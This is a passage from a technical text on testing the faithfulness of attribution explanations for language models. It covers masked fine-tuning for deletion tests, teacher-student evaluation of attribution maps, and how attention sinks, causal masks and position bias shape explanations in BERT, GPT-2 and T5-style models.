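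Replacing even one word with the mask token can make the test unreliable for ordinary classifiers, because they may have lost the ability to handle that token during fine-tuning. One solution is to retrain the classifier on texts without the supposedly important words, but this takes a lot of compute and tests a different model from the original. Also, if the attribution explains the correct class, the positions of the deleted words depend on that class, and the retrained model can learn to predict the class from those positions.

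### Fine-tuning with masks

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, instead train the classifier from the start to handle missing words. In each training batch, they leave half of the texts unchanged. For each of the others, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They can then run deletion tests on the finished model without retraining it.

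The base and large versions of RoBERTa were fine-tuned on 16 classification datasets, with five training runs per dataset. The tasks included sentiment, paraphrase detection, question answering and medical diagnosis. Performance on unmasked texts didn't fall on average, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The large model failed to learn two artificial reasoning tasks in up to three of the five runs.

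A completely masked text reveals only its length, so a model given one should do about as well as always guessing the most common class. Models fine-tuned with masks performed at about that level, while ordinary classifiers did worse. Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' internal states on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. For models fine-tuned with masks, a statistical test generally found no sign that the test texts were unusual, except on a few datasets when every token was masked. Finding no such sign doesn't prove that the inputs are normal, because the test can only detect unusual ones.

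To measure faithfulness, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, recalculated the attribution on the remaining text, masked another 10%, and continued until nothing was left. Recalculating deals with duplicated evidence, because "wonderful" can move up the ranking once "great" is gone. The table shows how far performance fell below that with random masking, in percentage points averaged over all masking rates. SST-2 contains film review sentences, and bAbI-2 is an artificial question-answering task. The model is the base version of RoBERTa:

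| Attribution method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, without signs | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Masking one token at a time | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Masking one token at a time, without signs | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Search for the most damaging masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Gradient times input did worse than random masking on SST-2. Keeping the signs made a large difference for integrated gradients and single-token masking. A signed ranking removes the evidence for the correct class first, which can push the classifier towards the wrong answer, while an unsigned ranking removes evidence for and against that class together. Norms discard the sign, which is another reason to be careful with software that displays them by default.

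The search tries many masking orders and keeps the most damaging ones, so it directly optimizes the measure in the table. On bAbI-2 with the base model, it improved on single-token masking by 0.9 points but took about 21 hours instead of 39 minutes.

These results somewhat favour masking methods because the test itself masks tokens. Madsen and colleagues expected this advantage, since the model had learned to handle masks. They ran integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and 20 steps, and a mask baseline might have narrowed the gap. The comparison is strong evidence that masking finds the words whose removal hurts performance, but weaker evidence that masking is the most faithful method in general.

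Madsen and colleagues also claim that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. They can't test this directly, because the same deletion test isn't valid for an ordinary classifier, so they compare their results with an earlier study that retrained RoBERTa after each deletion. On SST-2, the length of the gradient scored 40% of a theoretical optimum with their method and 26% with retraining. The models and procedures differed, so the improvement could come from the test as well as from the explanations.

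The main practical objection to this test is that developers have to plan for it before training. It can't validate explanations of a classifier already in use unless that classifier had masked fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it again would create a different model. The experiments cover only classification with a masked language model. Madsen and colleagues expect the approach to work for generated text with a suitable performance measure, but T5 would first need a mask token and training with it.

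### Faithfulness and human word alignments

Deletion tests are an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Comparing an attribution with word alignments made by people measures plausibility, because those people knew what the words meant but not how the model used them. The low alignment error rates of ALTI+ are therefore evidence of plausibility.

A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. A word alignment program such as FastAlign could link "noir" to "black" without access to the translation model. Its alignments might closely match those made by people, but they would explain nothing about the model.

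A faithful explanation can also be implausible. Suppose nearly all the dogs in a translation model's training data were black, and the model writes "noir" whenever it sees "dog", whatever colour the source mentions. A faithful attribution would attribute "noir" to "dog", but a comparison with human alignments would count this as an error, because people align "noir" with "black". Changing "black" to "white" in the source would show that the colour word didn't determine the output, since the model would still write "noir".

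Human alignments are still useful for finding bugs. If a good translation model's attributions all fall one word to the right of the human alignments, the likely cause is an indexing error. If the mismatch is less regular, the analyst needs a deletion test to find out whether the attribution method or the model is responsible.

### Can an explanation teach another model?

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested attributions by giving them to a second translation model, the student. They argue that if an attribution captures how the first model, the teacher, relates source and translation, it should help the student make better predictions.

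Nourbakhsh and colleagues used Inseq to compute attribution maps from two teachers, Marian-MT, with about 74 million parameters, and mBART, with 610 million. They used eight attribution methods, and each map scored every pair of source and target tokens. For each of three language pairs, they then trained a small student from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs. They combined the map with the attention scores in the student's encoder by adding, multiplying, averaging or replacing. The student received the map during both training and testing.

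Multiplication worked best. The table shows the BLEU scores of students that received Marian-MT's maps, for translation into English (higher is better):

| Map given to the student | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 |
| Gradient times activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
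| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 |
| Length of the gradient | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 |

Value zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much the state at another position changes. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients over random baselines and points between each baseline and the input.

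With mBART's maps, value zeroing was best for all three language pairs. Attention weights came second with multiplication, but with the other three operations they slightly lowered the score for German. mBART's attention gave the last source token high weight for every target token, so the attention weights gave the student little useful information unless they were multiplied in.

The ranking partly reflects the choice of layer. Gradient times activation is the same calculation as gradient times input but applied to a later layer, which raised the German score from 33.7 to 37.7. The attention and value-zeroing maps were averages over layers, while the remaining gradient methods used the input embeddings.

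These large gains don't show that the maps are faithful. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map from the correct translation and gave it to the student at test time, so the map could reveal part of the answer. In an extreme case, each column of the map could simply encode its target word. A student that learned the code could reproduce the translation perfectly, even though the map would contain no information about how the teacher worked. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealized and treat the scores as a way to compare methods, not as normal translation results.

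They also ran a version intended to test faithfulness, in which the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translation. The ranking stayed much the same. The best maps raised BLEU from 54.6 to 75.4 for German, from 53.4 to 83.0 for French and from 59.5 to 82.8 for Arabic. This version comes closer to testing faithfulness because the target is the teacher's own output. But the map still depends on the text the student has to predict, so the same leak is possible.

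Random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points and nearly diagonal maps by 3 to 4, so the student needed a meaningful pattern. Neither control separates information about the teacher from information about the translation. A better control would be a map from a word alignment program that has no access to the teacher. If that map helped the student as much as value zeroing did, the gain from value zeroing couldn't be evidence of faithfulness.

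The gains came from adding the maps to the encoder's self-attention, which relates source tokens only to one another. This is also hard to reconcile with faithfulness, because a map from source to target tokens has the same layout as cross-attention, where adding the maps rarely helped and often did harm. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the encoder makes information about the whole future translation available to the student. They suspect that the maps failed in cross-attention because the student's translation could differ from the text the maps were made for.

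They also trained a separate network to reconstruct each map from the source and target texts. The better this network identified the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token, the more the map helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 across methods. They conclude that a student benefits most from patterns that a Transformer can easily reproduce. A map can be easy to reproduce and still misrepresent the teacher, since a faithful map may be irregular.

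The study is therefore better evidence about which maps contain useful translation information than about which maps explain Marian-MT or mBART. To test how well a map explains the teacher model, an analyst could delete the source tokens that the map ranks highest and measure the change in the teacher's probability for its original translation.

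## How explanations differ between the model types

Attributions for GPT-2 and BERT can look different even when both pass a deletion test. Some differences follow from the architecture, whatever the models have learned. Others come from training or the attribution method.

### Differences that must appear

In a decoder-only model, the causal mask hides later tokens, so gradients, deletion and rollout all assign an attribution score of exactly zero to every token after the predicted one. In BERT, words on both sides of a blank can receive credit, though they may not. In T5, credit can go to any source word but only to earlier words of the output.

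GPT-2 sees only the left context, so its left share of attribution is always 100%, and finding that it relies on the left context more than BERT does is uninformative. A fairer comparison uses only the words that both models can see. For "The key to the cabinets (blank) old", an analyst can check whether "key" gets a higher attribution score than "cabinets" when each model chooses between "is" and "are". BERT also sees "old", so it makes sense to repeat its attribution with that word masked.

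The causal mask also prevents the state at a source word from containing information about later words. When T5 and a decoder-only model translate "the bank of the river", attribution may give "river" a high score for the translation of "bank" in both models. T5's encoder can combine the two words at "bank", but the decoder-only model can combine them only at "river" or later.

T5 also has separate totals for the source and the prefix, while a decoder-only model has them only if the analyst marks where the prompt ends.

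### How much of a word its own state keeps

Analysts often treat the state recorded at the token "dog" as the model's representation of "dog". How accurate this is depends on the layer and on what the model learned to predict.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer models for translation, next-token prediction and masked-token prediction. The architecture, the data and the initial weights were the same for all three tasks, except that the two language models used only the source side of the translation data. The researchers grouped the states of frequent tokens into 10,000 clusters at each layer and measured how much a state's cluster reveals about the input token:

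| Training task | Information about the input token, from the bottom layer to the top |
|---|---|
| Next token | falls |
| Translation (encoder) | falls much less sharply |
| Masked token | falls, then returns in the top two layers |

The return of information about the input token in the masked model reflects the model's prediction more than its retention of the input, because in this test the input token was also the correct answer. Voita and colleagues then looked only at positions where a random token had replaced the original. There, information about the random token fell from layer to layer, while information about the original rose. A state near the top of a masked model is therefore better evidence of the model's prediction at that position than of the input token there.

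The translation encoder and the masked model both attend in both directions, so the attention mask can't be the cause of their differences. The next-token model has a different mask and a different task from the other two, so either or both could have caused the sharper fall. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because models trained on different tasks differed far more than models trained on the same task from different initial weights.

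Voita and colleagues measured a token's influence by stopping the other positions from attending to it in one layer and recording how much those positions' states changed. Rare tokens had an extreme influence in the first layer of the translation encoder and in every layer of the next-token model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. When they retrained the translation and next-token models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence disappeared. Masked training always includes such corruption, which probably explains the difference better than bidirectional attention does.

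Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much each input token contributes to BERT's states. They took the gradient of a state with respect to every input embedding and converted the lengths of these gradients to shares of their total. The median share of the token at the state's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so equal shares would have been about 1.7%. In the last layer, the state's own token was still the largest contributor in 70% of cases.

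A word with a small share can still be recovered from the final state. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the final states back to the input embeddings, then looked up the nearest token in the same text, which was the right one 93% of the time. The shares measure how sensitive a state is to each input, which is different from what another program can recover from that state.

With ALTI, Ferrando and colleagues found much larger shares in translation encoders. On average, a final state kept 41% from its own token in the bilingual model and just over 47% in the multilingual one. The two methods calculate shares differently, so these figures don't establish that translation encoders mix words less than BERT does, although the mild fall in Voita and colleagues' translation encoder fits that idea. Suppose a state's own token contributes 10 and each of 40 other tokens contributes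 2. The own share is 10/90, or 11%. If a method sets 35 of the small contributions to zero, the own share rises to 10/20, or 50%. ALTI sets a contribution to zero when its vector is too far from the output, while gradient lengths are rarely exactly zero. ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which the gradients include. Finding out how much of the gap between BERT's 11% and the bilingual encoder's 41% comes from the models themselves would require applying one method to both, on the same texts.

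### Special tokens

Both BERT and decoder-only models put large attention weights on tokens that have no meaning of their own. These tokens are called attention sinks. In BERT's middle layers, the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, gets the most attention. In decoder-only models, the first token usually does, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). The paper compares an attention sink to a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Earlier researchers had suggested that BERT's attention to the separator serves this purpose. T5-like translation models seem to use the source's end-of-sentence token in a similar way.

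Brunner and colleagues tested this idea on BERT by subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on a head's output. They call the remainder effective attention. When a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions, different weights can produce the same output. For example, if a head has one dimension and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 2. In BERT's middle layers, the attention peak at the separator token disappeared after the subtraction.

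BERT's attention heads have 64 dimensions, and for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, the correction generally has no effect: effective attention is identical to ordinary attention, even if the separator's value vector is close to zero. For these short texts, it is better to measure the length of the weighted value vectors.

Similar-looking sinks can have different causes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce the sink in GPT-2 and notes that each is absent from some other models that still have sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some decoder-only models have more than one sink, so leaving out the first token may not remove every sink from an attention map.

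An attribution can also give a sink a high score. In Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE, the beginning-of-text token received much of the attribution. Deleting a sink or moving it to a baseline of zeros shifts the attention heads' weight elsewhere, which could disrupt almost any prediction, so a high score may measure this disruption. Holding the sink fixed avoids the problem in all the model types, as long as the analyst also holds BERT's separator and T5's end-of-sentence token fixed.

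### Early and late positions

The causal mask helps explain why the first token is the usual sink in decoder-only models. Take three tokens, and let every position spread its attention equally over the tokens it can attend to. After one layer, the third position has taken one third from each token. In the second layer, it again takes one third from each position, but those positions now hold mixtures. The first still consists entirely of token 1, the second is half token 1, and the third is one third token 1. The share of token 1 is therefore

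$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 61\% .$$

The table continues the calculation. The last column includes the residual connection at Abnar and Zuidema's fixed weight of one half:

| Layers | Tokens 1, 2 and 3, attention only | Tokens 1, 2 and 3, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
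| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |
| 12 | over 99.9%, under 0.1%, almost 0 | 94%, 5%, 1% |

Without a mask, the attention-only shares stay at one third each, however many layers there are.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens for unequal attention weights as well. In a causal network with only attention layers and bounded weights, the first token's share of the credit approaches 100% as layers are added. With a prefix mask, which lets the prompt tokens attend to one another, the credit converges on the prompt as a whole, and every prompt token keeps some of it. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Gu and colleagues in which sinks appeared on the first token under a causal mask and on all the prompt tokens under a prefix mask. This is good evidence that the mask affects where sinks form. In BERT, every token can attend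 to every other, so the mask can't be what singles out the separator.

Position encodings can shift credit in the opposite direction. One common type, ALiBi, lowers each attention score by $m$ times the distance between the two tokens. According to Wu and colleagues' formula, the most influential token is about $t/(e^m - 1)$ positions back, where $t$ is the number of layers. With 12 layers, that is 7 positions for $m=1$ and 18 for $m=0.5$.

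Real decoder-only models don't give nearly all their credit to the first token, even with dozens of layers. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue that rollout gives attention too much weight relative to the residual connection. They estimate the weight $\lambda$ of attention in each layer from the lengths of the vectors:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert \text{new state} \rVert + \lVert \text{attention output} \rVert - \lVert \text{old state} \rVert}{2\,\lVert \text{new state} \rVert} .$$

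If the old state has length 10, the attention output has length 2 and the new state has length 10.5, then $\lambda$ is 2.5/21, or about 12%, instead of the usual 50%. With this value in all 12 layers, the three tokens in the example get 42%, 22% and 37% of the credit. The first token no longer gets nearly all of it, and the middle token now gets the least.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with the average gradient length at each position in ten decoder-only models of 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three text collections. They measured how far credit would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. This distance averaged 0.62 when rollout used attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half residual and 0.09 with the estimated weights. The gradient profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end than in the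 middle.

An extreme preference for the first token in a rollout map is therefore mostly an artefact of the method, although a milder preference for early tokens is real. The study covers only causal models. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT, a word's nearest neighbours contributed most at every depth, and distant words gained influence in deeper layers. Since BERT's attention can reach any distance in a single layer, they conclude that the model learned this local pattern from data.

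Training data can also create a U-shape. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a label in a sequence of eight items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. When it was always first or last, a two-layer network with position encodings did best at both ends and worst in the middle. An analyst can separate the effects of position and content in a trained model by moving the same sentence to different places in the prompt and repeating the attribution. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) changed the causal mask in earlier layers and found that attention in later layers changed too, which suggests that the hidden states themselves carry information about position.

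### Translation with and without an encoder

When a decoder-only model translates, it divides its attention between the source and the translation generated so far. *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023) argues that such a model attends less and less to the source as the translation grows, and calls this attention degeneration. It supports this with a theoretical analysis of how sensitive the attention output is to the source.

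Part of the decline in attention to the source occurs simply because the prefix gets longer. If the source has 20 tokens and attention is spread equally over all tokens, the source gets 67% of the weight when the prefix has 10 tokens and 33% when it has 40. In T5's cross-attention, the weights on the source always add up to 100%, because the prefix has its own attention layer. A plot comparing the models would therefore show attention to the source falling in the decoder-only model but not in T5, even if both used the source equally.

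Voita, Sennrich and Titov's 2020 study of relevance propagation also found a falling source share in an encoder-decoder model, so it is not unique to decoder-only models.

*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) applies ALTI to decoder-only models instead of relying on attention weights. It puts the whole context and the translation in one contribution matrix per layer, then measures how much each part of the context contributes, including any example translations in the prompt. This is closer to ALTI+ for encoder-decoder models than an attention map is. But the matrices are causal, so multiplying them across layers may inflate the contribution of whatever comes first. If the first example translation scores highest, an analyst would need to reorder the examples before concluding that the model relied on it most.

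The large source contributions in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, the 2025 study of gender-neutral translation, suggest that its models used the source heavily, but don't show whether that use declined during a translation.

Deleting a word from the same source and scoring the same fixed translation would compare the two models directly. If deleting "black" lowers the log-probability of "noir" by 3.8 in both models, they depend on that word equally, even if their attention weights differ. Repeating the test with long and short translations of the same source would show whether this dependence declines as the prefix gets longer.

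### Paired models

Most comparisons between model types use models that also differ in other ways. For example, the studies of agreement neurons and factual recall used models that differed in size and training data as well as in design.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed many of these differences in *Seq vs Seq*. Their Ettin models range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters and come in pairs, one encoder-only and one decoder-only. The models in a pair have the same layers, data and training schedule, but differ in the attention mask and the training task. The encoder learns to fill in blanks, and the decoder learns to predict the next token. For most of training, the encoder predicted only 30% of the tokens, so the decoder learned from over three times as many predictions on the same text.

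Weller and colleagues compared the pairs on tasks such as classification, retrieval and text generation, and included a case study of gender bias. No published study seems to compare the pairs' attributions or internal circuits. Such a study would rule out data, size and tokenizer as explanations for any differences, but it couldn't separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the training task.

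Separating the effects of the training task and the mask requires a third model that fills in blanks under a causal mask, and so uses only the words to the left. Comparing it with the Ettin decoder would show the effect of the training task, and comparing it with the encoder would show the effect of the mask. The remaining combination, next-token prediction without a causal mask, is useless because the model could copy the answer from its input. Raffel and colleagues also changed only the mask when they compared a causal model with a prefix language model, but they measured accuracy, not explanations.

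A trained autoregressive model can also be converted into a masked language model. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes doing this with the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 by removing the causal mask, adding a mask token to the vocabulary and training the model to fill blanks. All the weights carry over when the causal mask is restored. An analyst could compare explanations before and after the conversion, using as a control a second copy that gets the same amount of extra training with the causal mask in place.

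Converted models aren't equivalent to models trained for the task from the start. Weller and colleagues converted most of their finished models by training them on the opposite task for another 50 billion tokens. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an original encoder with 400 million parameters still beat a converted decoder with 1 billion. A converted Ettin decoder still predicts each token at the position before it, as next-token models do.

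Even with a matched pair of models, choosing baselines is a problem because only the model trained to fill blanks has a mask token. Madsen and colleagues give the lack of a natural baseline as one reason they abandoned autoregressive models. If one attribution uses the mask token as its baseline and the other uses zeros, some of the difference between them may come from the baselines. Running both models with a zero baseline as well gives an idea of how much.

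### Patterns, causes and tests

| Observed pattern | Likely causes | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder-only model gives later words no credit, while BERT does | causal mask | none needed; any credit for later words in the decoder is a bug |
| BERT's states keep a smaller share of their own token than a translation encoder's | training task, attribution method | apply one method to both models on the same texts |
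| Rare words influence next-token models more in the lower layers | uncorrupted training inputs | retrain with some input tokens replaced at random |
| A special token gets large attention weights | real use of the token, or a near-zero value vector | measure the length of the weighted value vectors |
| Rollout credits mainly the first token | real influence, or too little weight on the residual connection | estimate the residual weights and compare with deletion |
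| The beginning and end of a prompt get more credit than the middle | architecture, training data, content of the text | move the same sentence to different positions |
| Attention to the source falls in decoder-only translation | longer prefix in the same softmax, or less use of the source | delete source words at each step with the translation fixed |
| T5 appears to use its source more than a decoder-only model uses its prompt | software that leaves out T5's prefix, or real use | give credit to source and prefix in both models |
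| BERT and a decoder-only model use different neurons for the same task | size, data, tokenizer, mask, training task | compare an Ettin pair, then add a model that fills blanks under a causal mask |
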